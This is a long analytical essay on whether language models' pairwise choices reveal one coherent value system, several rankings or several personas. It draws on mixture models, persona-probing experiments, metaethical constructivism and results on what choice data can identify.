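A failure of strong transitivity does not establish that there are several rankings. Chawla and colleagues list two other explanations from the literature: a chooser may compare items on more than one dimension, or the noise may be correlated across comparisons. They pursued the third explanation, aggregation, by extending the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · exp θₖ(i) / (exp θₖ(i) + exp θₖ(j)) ].

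Each component k is one ranking in the mixture. The weight πₖ is the share of answers that come from that component, and θₖ(i) is item i's score within it. αₖ is the probability that an answer from the component is a coin toss. The researchers included it because models often refuse to choose in hard moral cases or say that they are picking at random. If α is zero and the scores are far apart, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on Condorcet's three rankings reproduce the rates of 80, 80 and 60 per cent.

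The fitting procedure allowed up to five components and favoured solutions with few. To summarise the result, the researchers used an effective number of components,

k_eff = exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ ),

which is 1 when one ranking settles everything and 2 when two rankings share the answers equally. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 it is about 2.6, because the two smaller rankings count for less than a full component each. These are the estimates:

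| | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |
| Human participants | 2.57 | | | |

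A dagger marks a fit that the researchers flagged for poor convergence, meaning that repeated runs of the estimation did not reliably reach the same answer. Without the four flagged fits, 15 of the remaining 24 fits for language models have clearly more than one component. Figures close to five also need caution, because in tests on artificial data with a known number of rankings, the procedure recovered up to four well but did worse with five.

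Extra components always help a model fit the answers it has seen, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions on pairs the models had not seen. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the choice rates in the fifth. They scored the predictions by squared error in the rate, which is more demanding than scoring only which option wins. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry scale in most cases, even when the single scale had its own coin-toss term. The gains were largest for the runaway car and half-lives.

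For jokes and city populations, however, the gains were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the answers to those tasks come from nearly a single component, but their estimates show more than one component in nine of the fourteen fits. In those nine, the additional rankings do little to improve predictions for new pairs, so there is less reason to believe in them.

Gemma 4 31B's answers about the runaway car fail the strong test under every wording and order, but the mixture model assigns them a single ranking. The same is true of Gemma 3 12B's answers about half-lives. A blend of rankings does not seem to explain why these answers are irregular, so one of the other two explanations may be right. It is also unclear whether choice data can separate these explanations at all, and some tests reject mixtures too.

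### What the components look like

The runaway-car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The human answers are a useful check on the method because they are known to come from many people. Chawla and colleagues found three components in them, each a different ranking of whom to spare. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, is roughly the opposite and favours doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The third, with the remaining 15 per cent, is essentially uncorrelated with Gemma 4 31B's ranking.

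Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, has two components, and neither matches any of the main human outlooks. One favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The two models' overall rankings are almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

Some components more likely capture irregular errors than moral outlooks. If each were a moral outlook, DeepSeek-R1 14B would have nearly five, about twice as many as the human participants. The factual tasks also support the error explanation. Denver is the nineteenth-largest American city, but two of DeepSeek's components, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, rank it third, while the dominant component ranks it 41st. These differences probably come from inconsistent information about the city, not from different outlooks.

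Chawla and colleagues accept this for the factual tasks, which they say show "structured confusion", but they read the components in the moral and aesthetic tasks as different systems of value. The formula and the estimates are the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on the subject of the question. A single component doesn't guarantee a considered view either. The researchers suggest that models that know little about half-lives fall back on one uninformative ranking.

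The image of a parliament suggests a stronger claim about what happens inside a model than the researchers make. They explain in a footnote that models behave as if preference orderings generated their answers, and that the paper implies no mechanism. They also list as a limitation that the components haven't been independently validated, and propose looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

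Even on the "as if" reading, the results weaken one argument for a shared system of values, which is based on Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have increasingly similar utilities. Chawla and colleagues show that two models, such as Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B, can have similar overall rankings while some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but share some components.

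### Why a model might contain characters

The persona version of this view is based on how language models learn to predict text. Suppose that half the authors in a collection of texts rank three things X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. A program that ignored who was writing could predict each comparison no better than chance, but one that used an author's first comparison to work out which half the author belonged to could predict all the others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes the general point that a speaker's persona and situation together predict what the speaker does, so a model that infers the persona will predict the text better.

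Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story that a Claude model continued before it was trained as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what each of them wants and believes. Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant as another such character, so they are willing to attribute goals and values to it, as readers do to David, but are wary of attributing them to the model.

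Another account holds that the model need not settle on one character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compare a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object. The player only makes sure that each answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and every answer rules out more objects. Similarly, a chatbot keeps open a set of roles that fit the conversation so far, though they don't mean that the model explicitly represents these roles. On this account, the standard choice experiment is an odd way to study values, because each question starts a new conversation, in which almost nothing has yet narrowed the set of roles.

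*R²A* (2026), a study of how to make models take on personas better, puts the idea into a formula. With a sum in place of the original integral, it is

P(response | situation, instruction) = Σ_z q(z | situation, instruction) · P(response | situation, z),

where z is a persona and q is the probability that the model adopts it. This has the same form as the mixture of rankings, with q in place of the weights πₖ. One difference is that q depends on the prompt, whereas the weights in the mixture of rankings are fixed for the whole experiment. The formula describes behaviour and does not require separate parts of the network for choosing a persona and for acting it out.

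### How much room the Assistant leaves

A model that can play many characters may still play some more often than others. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants can recognise their own text, while models without that training cannot. It concludes that if a model has a self, that self is the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of several models as they played a range of characters. The activity varied mainly along a dimension that closely matched the difference between the default Assistant and the other characters.

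This matters for experiments that use no persona prompt. If the Assistant accounts for 98 per cent of q, all the other characters together could change a choice rate by at most two percentage points, far too little to explain components that each determine a quarter of the answers. The other characters could have a larger effect if the Assistant's share were smaller, and *The Assistant Axis* does conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. But the drift away from the Assistant that it reports occurred in particular kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, and a single question about two cities is unlikely to cause it.

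Inconsistent answers can also come from one character that the model portrays badly. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 being asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas about the Assistant, as an actor might struggle with contradictory stage directions. Fitting a mixture model to answers like these could easily produce two components, even though the answers all came from one character.

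### One model, many politicians

When a prompt names a character, the ranking can change a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than thirty politicians and party averages by putting a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual forced choice. Among the simulated politicians compared, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had the most similar utilities, with a correlation of 0.98, while Sanders and Donald Trump had the least similar, at 0.13.

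The correlation of 0.98 shows that the two simulated politicians had stable rankings as well as similar views, because two sets of utilities cannot correlate that highly if random error makes up much of either one. A model can therefore produce orderly preferences for a character whose point of view nobody takes to be the model's own, so the orderliness of the Assistant's preferences is weaker evidence of a standpoint. The lower correlation is harder to interpret, because either a real difference in values or a noisy simulation of Trump would reduce it.

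Personas affect how models play games as well as how they answer forced choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 24 descriptions of how much to care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played games in which these aims conflict. In one two-player game, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the pair. The researchers estimated which priorities best explained the moves, allowing for short-sighted planning and random mistakes. The estimated priorities broadly followed the descriptions, though the match varied with the model and the game.

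All of this is compatible with a single underlying valuer, since a person can also argue a politician's case or play a miser without changing their own values. The question is whether anything underlying stays the same as the characters change.

### What the Assistant and an evil persona share

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin examined the model's internals to address this question. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted utilities to its choices. They did this for seven personas: the default Assistant, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character who enjoys causing suffering. They selected the six prompted personas from a larger set for their differing preferences. The evil persona's utilities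 correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from the network's internal activity, and applied it to the network's activity under the other personas. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.146, but the actual correlation was +0.243. The probe had apparently learned something closer to whether a task is good by the current persona's standards, so different tasks count as good when the persona changes.

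This also held for personas other than the Assistant. In all 42 combinations, a probe trained on one persona and tested on another predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did. But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about six per cent of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, so the probe does not detect most of what distinguishes one task from another for that persona.

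An intervention gives stronger evidence that the personas share some machinery. The researchers added the probe's direction to the network's activity over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. Across the six prompted personas, changing this push from strongly against a task to strongly in favour of it raised the rate of choosing that task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. The push could even make the evil persona choose a helpful task over a harmful one, which is hard to explain if the direction only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

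The sharing may be limited to certain models or kinds of persona. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into the weights of a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and one trained on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Probes did transfer to characters trained into the weights of a small Llama model, so this way of creating a persona cannot alone explain the failure in Qwen. The researchers suggest that smaller models may compress preferences into shared mechanisms while larger ones keep them more separate.

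### Is shared machinery a shared valuer?

The personas' shared use of this machinery does not show that one valuer stands behind them all. A standpoint consists of attitudes from which particular things count as good, and the Assistant and the evil persona largely disagree about which things those are. The shared machinery is more like the word "good", which two people can use in the same sense while applying it to opposite things. Training would also tend to produce this kind of sharing without any common valuer, because a network that has to predict many speakers can do so more efficiently by using one representation for whatever the current speaker favours.

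If a single valuer lies behind the different personas, its preferences should leave some trace in their choices. An actor playing a torturer may draw on his own feelings to imagine the torturer's pleasure, but his own tastes might still show in how he plays the part. Some people imagine language models this way, as a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

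Gilg and colleagues looked for such a trace by examining the probes' errors. If every persona had Assistant-like preferences underneath, the errors should have leaned towards the Assistant's preferences, whichever persona the probe was trained on. Instead they leaned towards the training persona's. After the researchers allowed for this, the errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and several other personas' about as much. The researchers conclude that there is no clear persona-independent attractor.

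This is stronger evidence against a hidden Assistant than against a hidden valuer of some other kind. On the shoggoth view, the Assistant is a mask too, so the creature behind it need not share the tastes of the Assistant or any of the other six personas. The test would probably miss preferences unlike all seven. Longer training on completing tasks may also change the situation, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether it could produce agency that belongs to no persona.

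Gilg and colleagues suggest that a being for whom things can go well or badly probably needs broadly consistent preferences, which would make personas better candidates than the models that produce them. If the Assistant's own answers came from several conflicting rankings, it would fall short of that standard for the same reason the model does.

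## The view that a standpoint takes more than a consistent ranking

The two views so far differ on how many rankings lie behind a language model's choices, but both locate the valuer in a ranking. Several moral philosophers hold instead that a point of view consists of judgments about reasons, commitments and plans, and that a preference ordering is at most a by-product. They were writing about people, but anyone who credits a model with its own point of view is using a notion these philosophers have spent decades trying to define. Their accounts therefore help show what the choice experiments would have to find to support that claim.

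### Reasons that follow from other judgments

Street holds that things are valuable because creatures value them. This makes it hard to see how anyone could be wrong about what they have reason to do. Her solution, in the 2008 paper *Constructivism about Reasons*, is that a fact is a reason for an agent to do something if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains that a judgment withstands this scrutiny if it follows from the agent's other judgments and the non-normative facts, whether or not the agent works this out.

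In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street frames the idea in terms of a practical point of view. On her account, a claim about reasons is true if it follows from within that point of view. Her example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks Ann still has a reason to buy one, because of her own devotion to counting and what calculators do. This reason doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of the hobby.

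Street added in 2012 that someone who had entered the world with radically different values would have had radically different reasons. A standpoint therefore need not be admirable. Guardo notes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that her view allows for an ideally coherent Caligula who has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Likewise, the rate at which GPT-4o seems to trade American lives for Japanese ones is not evidence for or against its having a standpoint.

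The 2008 paper explains how the judgments in a standpoint hang together, using a case of means and ends. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and she knows that a plane is the only way. If she also "judges" that she has no reason whatsoever to board one, Street's verdict is that she isn't judging at all, just as a parent without children is not a parent. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, sets out how Street gets from there to a conclusion about reasons:

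1. Anyone who judges that she must get to Rome, and sees that a plane is the only way, also judges that she has a reason to board one.
2. If a plane is the only way but she doesn't know it, she still has a reason to board one by her own lights.
3. The judgment that she has this reason therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments.
4. So she has the reason.

The handout's objection is that the last step needs a substantive assumption, that an agent's own standards determine what she has reason to do. Street denies making any such assumption. The first three steps are enough here because they show that Street thinks a standpoint contains ends, and links from those ends to whatever would achieve them.

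Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, propose a correction that makes the contents of a standpoint more explicit. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself, so a decision follows from her commitments, "to buy a calculator", not the claim that she has reason to buy one. They represent her standpoint as a set of plans and beliefs, such as the plan to count blades of grass and the belief that counting them requires a calculator. On their account, Ann ought to buy a calculator if she buys one in every possible world where her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans.

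### Why this coherence is not transitivity

Street's other rules for judging are of the same kind, and none of them refers to a ranking. Sankaran's *Two Essays on Constructivism* (2014) collects them from Street's 2008 paper. One rule is that nobody can judge, in full awareness, that a fact both is and is not a reason for the same act. Another is that nobody can judge that only facts of a certain kind are reasons for an act, recognise that some fact is not of that kind, and still judge it to be a reason for that act.

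A transitive ranking can leave open whether the chooser connects her ends to the means they require. Suppose a researcher offers Ann pairs drawn from four outcomes, and she always ranks finishing the count first, getting halfway through it second, keeping her money third, and owning a calculator last. Her six choices contain no cycles, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent them. If she can finish only with a calculator, she has a reason to buy one, but her choices don't show whether she sees that reason. She may have put the calculator last because she hasn't realised what it is for. Or she may know what it is for and think, sensibly, that a calculator is worth nothing apart from the counting. To find out, the researcher would have to ask her what she takes to be a reason for what.

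Street's rules don't forbid cycles either. On Greif's reconstruction, she decides whether a rule is part of judging by asking whether someone who broke it would still count as judging. A diner might pick soup over salad, salad over a sandwich, and the sandwich over soup, because he weighs warmth, freshness and price differently in each comparison. His choices are odd, but he still seems to judge each time that one lunch is better. Street could add a rule against such cycles, but she would then have to say that he isn't judging.

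The experiment about Bob's promotion comes closest of the choice experiments to what Street describes, because a creature that understood means and ends would value hard work according to its likely results. But Mazeika and colleagues inferred this pattern by comparing separately estimated utilities, so it remains unclear whether any model treats the higher salary as a reason for the work.

Street's account leaves some room for treating coherent choices as evidence of values, because it does not restrict a standpoint to reflective judgments. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, the attitudes she counts as evaluative include desires, approval and unreflective tendencies to experience one thing as counting in favour of another. A model's steady leaning towards one option might be such a tendency. But the tendency must involve taking something to favour an act, and a reliable "A" could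 have many other explanations.

### Whose judgments set the standard?

Street's definition refers to the agent's *other* judgments, so nobody can apply it without first deciding which judgments belong to the agent. I call this the ownership problem. Street does say that the standards come from the agent whose reasons are in question, not from whoever is discussing them. That helps once we know who the agents are, but it does not tell us how to assign judgments to agents. We hardly notice this task with people because each human body usually has one speaker.

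The result of a coherence check depends on how we attribute judgments to people. Suppose that one traveller judges that she must get to Rome tonight, another judges that there is no reason at all to board a plane, and a plane is the only way to get there. If we attribute both judgments to one person, that person is so incoherent that Street would deny that she is judging, but neither traveller has broken any rule if we attribute the judgments separately. We can't use the check to decide between these attributions, because it gives a different answer for each.

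*Applications in Metaethics* uses a contrast between two judgments to argue that Street relies on a substantive assumption. On Street's view, if I judge that I must get to Rome, I have a reason to take the necessary means. If I judge that *you* must get to Rome, I will think that you have a reason to board a plane, but you may not have one. Her theory therefore treats the same judgment very differently depending on whose reasons it is about.

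Street comes closest to an answer when she discusses conflicts between judgments. In her example, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to the judgment that is more deeply Beth's, meaning the one she holds more strongly and that is closer to the centre of her web of judgments. Street adds in a footnote that we should identify an agent with her strongest and most central values.

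This helps to rank judgments within Beth's web, but we have to know which judgments belong to the web before we can find its centre. If we applied the rule to the pooled opinions of a crowd, it would pick out the values the crowd held most firmly and widely, even though there might be no one who held that combination. The rule can also fail to give an answer for a single person. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her moral views and her fear of rejection, and asks whether one strong value outweighs several weaker ones. The idea of valuing doesn't seem to settle this.

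A language model offers at least three candidates for the agent: a single conversation, the Assistant across all its conversations, and the model across all its personas. In the standard experiments, a single conversation contains one answer, so there are no other explicit judgments to check it against, and Street says that a creature with only one value cannot be right or wrong to hold it. A defender could again count the answers the conversation would have given to other questions, since Street allows for implicit judgments. Taking the Assistant as the agent gives a much larger set of judgments, but assumes that its conversations share one point of view. Taking the whole model as the agent combines the Assistant's dislike of suffering with the evil persona's delight in it, and the combined judgments break Street's rules almost everywhere.

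### Wanting, endorsing and planning

A person can have desires that are not part of their standpoint. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to move you to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks, he is overpowered by a desire he does not identify with. If this addict always picks the drug over dinner, dinner over a walk, and the drug over a walk, his choices are transitive, stable and easy to predict, yet he disowns the option at the top of his ranking. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", a creature that does not care which of its desires moves it to act, and its choices could still fit a utility function perfectly.

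A person can endorse a want without judging it to be best. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of a later book by the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, describes another of Frankfurt's examples. A mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she commits herself to keeping the child because she cannot bring herself to give it away. Her decision expresses who she is, even though she still judges that the reasons favour adoption.

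Michael Bratman holds a similar view but appeals to plans and policies, including policies about how to deliberate. *Aligning with the Good* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2015) reports that he uses them to criticise Street. Bratman borrows a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man has to choose between looking after his sick mother and joining the Free French. He joins, and from then on the decision shapes what he treats as a reason. Yet he need not think that someone else in his place would be mistaken to stay. Judging that joining was the better course does seem to imply that they would be mistaken, because anyone who makes a value judgment claims that it is correct for everyone. So Bratman concludes that a commitment of the young man's will, not an evaluative judgment, determines where he stands.

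Mitchell-Yellin defends evaluative judgment by distinguishing judging something valuable from valuing it, which Street treats as the same. For example, he judges that a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but he has no wish to live it and isn't sad about missing it. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he takes valuing something to involve four tendencies: to judge it valuable, respond to it emotionally, see those emotions as appropriate, and have certain motivations. An agent's standpoint then consists of their evaluative judgments about things they also value. The young man can value the resistance without thinking that everyone must join it. He mainly asks others to respect his choice, and Mitchell-Yellin argues that a commitment of the will involves the same demand.

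The reply seems to meet Bratman's objection, but it makes standpoints harder to find, since judging something valuable is no longer enough to make it part of an agent's standpoint. A model that ranks a fall in poverty above a new species has shown at most the first of Scheffler's four tendencies.

Mitchell-Yellin suggests that the judgments in a standpoint have the form "X is worthwhile", and that judgments of the form "X is more worthwhile than Y" derive from the agent's commitments. Forced choices record only comparisons. Someone who thought a fall in poverty, a new species and a kayak were all splendid could give the same answers as someone who thought them all worthless. Fitted utilities can't distinguish these two cases, because the zero point on their scale is arbitrary. A negative utility means only that the outcome falls below that point, not that the model regards it as bad.

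### What makes many attitudes one agent's

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard answers the ownership problem directly. She asks what makes you one person even at a single moment, given that you are a bundle of wants, plans and experiences. She considers people whose surgeons have cut the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. If the halves tried to move the body in conflicting ways, neither would succeed, so they have to reach a decision together. She argues that you are one person at any given moment because you must act and have only one body to act with.

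Korsgaard's account also concerns how a decision looks to the person making it. When you deliberate, you think of yourself as something over and above your desires that chooses between them for reasons, even if the strongest desire in fact always wins. Seeing yourself this way means identifying with some principle of choice. In *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), she contrasts a "Combat Model" of the soul, where reason and passion struggle for control, with a "Constitutional Model", where each has its own role in producing action.

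For Korsgaard, people's unity over time comes from what they do. Careers and friendships take years, so people who pursue them have to cooperate with their future selves. Groups can become agents for the same reason. Korsgaard distinguishes a nation, which is a population with a shared history, from a state, which exists only when citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts and deciding together. She holds that the human body is the basic unit of action only given current technology. If a machine replaced someone with a replica every year, she would count the series as one person, provided it could carry out unified plans.

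On this account, a language model that runs as many copies could still be one agent, but something would have to force its many conversations to act together. Nothing in the choice experiments does so, because each answer comes from a separate conversation. If one conversation chose the kayak and another chose the new species, the two choices never had to be reconciled. In Korsgaard's terms, the fitted utilities are like an opinion poll of a nation, which can be accurate whether or not the nation has a government. Within a single conversation there is a little more pressure towards unity, because the model has to settle on one letter, but we can't tell from the letter whether the model followed a principle or just its strongest tendency.

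*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* questions whether an agent needs a principle. In Frankfurt's example, a mother identifies with a particular desire, to keep this child now, without adopting any general rule for herself or other mothers. Korsgaard would say that the desire is just one more force at work in the mother, but a reflective person can step back from a principle and see it the same way. If this argument is right, an agent may be able to make a choice its own without general rules, though it still has to identify with something.

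Carol Rovane argues in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) that a set of attitudes belongs to one agent if it includes a commitment to projects that require the whole set to be rationally unified, and so a commitment to achieving that unity. The agent need not have achieved it, but must treat a contradiction within the set as a problem to solve, which it need not do for a disagreement with somebody else. One human body can therefore contain several agents, and a group of people who deliberate as one can be a single agent.

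This view handles the two travellers more neatly than Street's definition does. They are two agents if neither thinks she has to reconcile her view of planes with the other's, and they could become one agent, for some purposes, by taking on a joint project that made each think she had to. For models, the number of valuers then depends on which conflicts the system works to resolve. A low rate of cycles doesn't reveal this, since the system may have reconciled its answers or they may never have conflicted.

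### Is there any room for mistakes?

Street and Korsgaard both treat coherence as part of what it is to judge or act, and critics object that this leaves no room for real mistakes. If an incoherent judgment doesn't count as a judgment, and an irrational action doesn't count as an action, then nobody ever judges incoherently or acts irrationally, but people plainly do both.

Street replies that her rules exclude only conflicts that someone holds at the same time and in full awareness, so two ordinary kinds of mistake remain possible. The first comes from ignorance. Street imagines a simple organism that values only its own survival and comes across a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. It has a reason not to eat the plant, and it would be wrong to think otherwise. The second comes from a judgment that fails scrutiny. Alex enjoys smoking, but he has projects for his seventies that require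 good health, and he may be giving his health less weight than he should, given those projects.

Greif thinks constructivism can't account for the second kind of mistake. Suppose that Alex sees all this, says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. He may be betraying his values, or he may have just changed them, in which case he has made no mistake. Greif finds nothing in constructivism that distinguishes the two cases. This doesn't seem enough to show that the mistake is impossible, since the cases can differ even if one act doesn't reveal how. If Alex has really changed his values, he should also stop saving for those projects and stop minding when his doctor gives him bad news. But Greif is right that a single choice is poor evidence either way.

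Direct contradictions cause a different problem. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who needs lunch and judges both that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. By Street's rule, neither counts as a judgment, so neither gives her a reason, even though both dishes are cheap and filling. Her judgment that she ought to have lunch doesn't give her a reason to choose either dish, because it gives her a reason only for necessary means, and neither dish is necessary. If sufficient means counted as well, a hungry person would have some reason to do anything that would end her hunger, however disastrous.

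Sankaran worries more generally that if an agent's own attitudes determine everything that follows from her judgments, then whatever seems right to her is right, and her judgments do not commit her to anything. He answers that the deliberation of a wider community determines what a judgment commits her to.

Korsgaard replies to the original objection by arguing that constitutive standards allow for bad examples. A house has to give shelter, but a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a defective one. Likewise, an action can unify the agent badly and still be an action. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* accepts the analogy but doubts that Korsgaard can use it, because her argument seems to imply that people either identify with a principle or are just a heap of impulses, with no obvious state in between. Unity comes in degrees, but the reviewer thinks she needs a further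 argument to show that action requires unity.

This affects how to read inconsistent answers from a model. GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car, for instance, depended on the order of the options. If GPT-4o had held the two conflicting judgments together in full awareness, Street would say that it had made neither. But the answers came from separate conversations, so the conflict never came up in any of them. The inconsistency could be a mistake by one valuer, a difference between two valuers, or a habit of answering "A" that involves no judgment.

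### What each account would want to observe

The accounts ask for different evidence, and a forced pairwise choice supplies little of it:

- Street would want to know which facts the agent takes to be reasons, and whether those judgments fit its ends and the available means. A bare "A" or "B" gives no reason. The test with Bob's promotion shows some sensitivity to means, but it goes beyond a simple pairwise choice.
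- For Frankfurt, the evidence would be the agent's attitude to its own wants. A ranking of outcomes omits this. Asking models to rate futures in which their preferences have reversed comes nearer, though each such future is just one more outcome to rank.
- Bratman would look for plans and policies that the agent keeps over time and uses to settle later questions. Asking the same question again in a new conversation shows that the answer is stable, but not that any earlier decision guided it.
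- Mitchell-Yellin's account calls for judgments that things are worthwhile in themselves, along with the emotions and motivations that make up valuing. The test records comparisons.
- Korsgaard would want to see the agent settle its conflicts by a principle that it treats as its own, and act as one over time. The test records which option won.
- Rovane would look for an effort to bring a particular set of attitudes into line. Separate conversations never present the agent with a conflict to resolve.

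An interpretationist can accept most of this list as further behaviour that the best interpretation has to fit, and researchers could test for some of it. For example, they could show a model two of its own conflicting answers in one conversation and see whether it revises one and keeps to the revision in later tasks. Asking the model to explain its choices would be easier, but the explanations would be weaker evidence, because a model that can rank outcomes as Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump can also give reasons for either ranking.

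## Whether choice data can tell one valuer from many

One valuer and many valuers would often produce the same choice rates. Defenders of a single value system point to how well one utility scale fits a model's choices, and their critics point to mixtures of orderings that fit better, but both arguments assume that the rates would differ.

### One noisy chooser or six decided ones

A Bradley–Terry chooser picks between two options with probabilities proportional to their strengths, which are the exponentials of their scores. If options X, Y and Z have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the chooser picks X over Y with probability 4/6, or 2/3, Y over Z with probability 2/3, and X over Z with probability 4/5.

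Suppose instead that a panel of 105 people answers the questions. Each member has a fixed ranking and always follows it, and a different member, picked at random, answers each question. The three options' strengths determine how many members hold each ranking. First place is filled in proportion to the strengths, and second place is filled the same way from the remaining two options. The share of members with the ranking XYZ is therefore 4/7 × 2/3, or 8/21.

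| Ranking | Share of panel | Members |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | 8/21 | 40 |
| XZY | 4/21 | 20 |
| YXZ | 8/35 | 24 |
| YZX | 2/35 | 6 |
| ZXY | 2/21 | 10 |
| ZYX | 1/21 | 5 |

In the panel, 70 members rank X above Y, 70 rank Y above Z and 84 rank X above Z, so its choice rates are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, exactly the same as the single chooser's. Collecting more answers to separate questions would only confirm the match.

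The same construction works for any random utility model. Drawing utilities for all the options at once, instead of only the two on offer, and sorting them gives a complete ranking. Over many draws, A ranks above B as often as A is chosen over B in the original model. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits this result to Block and Marschak, who showed in 1960 that a random utility model of pairwise choice is a mixture of rankings. This includes Thurstone's model with its unequal variances. Even if Mazeika and colleagues had matched GPT-4o's choice rates perfectly, a crowd in which each member had a fixed ranking would have matched them too.

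The panel needs no more numbers than the single chooser, since the same three strengths generate both, so the single chooser is not the simpler description in that respect. The only difference is that the single chooser draws new utilities for every question, while each panel member draws once and keeps those utilities for every question.

The three rates also do not determine which rankings are on the panel. A panel with only four of the rankings, in shares of 8/15 for XYZ, 2/15 each for XZY and YXZ, and 1/5 for ZYX, gives the same rates. Any estimate of how many orderings a model contains, including the component counts of Chawla and colleagues, therefore depends on both the data and assumptions about what each ordering looks like.

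Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine how different groups of choosers can produce the same choice rate. They suppose that some choosers have no preference and toss a coin when forced to pick. In the earlier example, the fall in poverty was chosen over the new species 80 per cent of the time. It could be that everyone picks the fall in poverty with probability 0.8, that 80 per cent of choosers always pick it and the rest never do, or that 60 per cent always pick it and 40 per cent toss a coin. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test using only anonymous forced choices can reliably tell such cases apart. When two cases produce the same rates, any test must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

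### Groups that decide together

The panel sends a different member to answer each question, but a group whose members settle every question jointly can look even more like a single valuer. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Conversely, if the members agree on the probabilities, a group that maximises such a sum is fully coherent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

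Suppose that two members assign these utilities:

| | Fall in poverty | New species | Kayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Second member | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Group | 10 | 13 | 8 |

The group ranks the new species first, although neither member does. Its choices never form a cycle, and it values an even chance of the fall in poverty or the kayak at 9, halfway between their separate values of 10 and 8. The gamble tests that Mazeika and colleagues used to strengthen their case would therefore not reveal that the group has two members.

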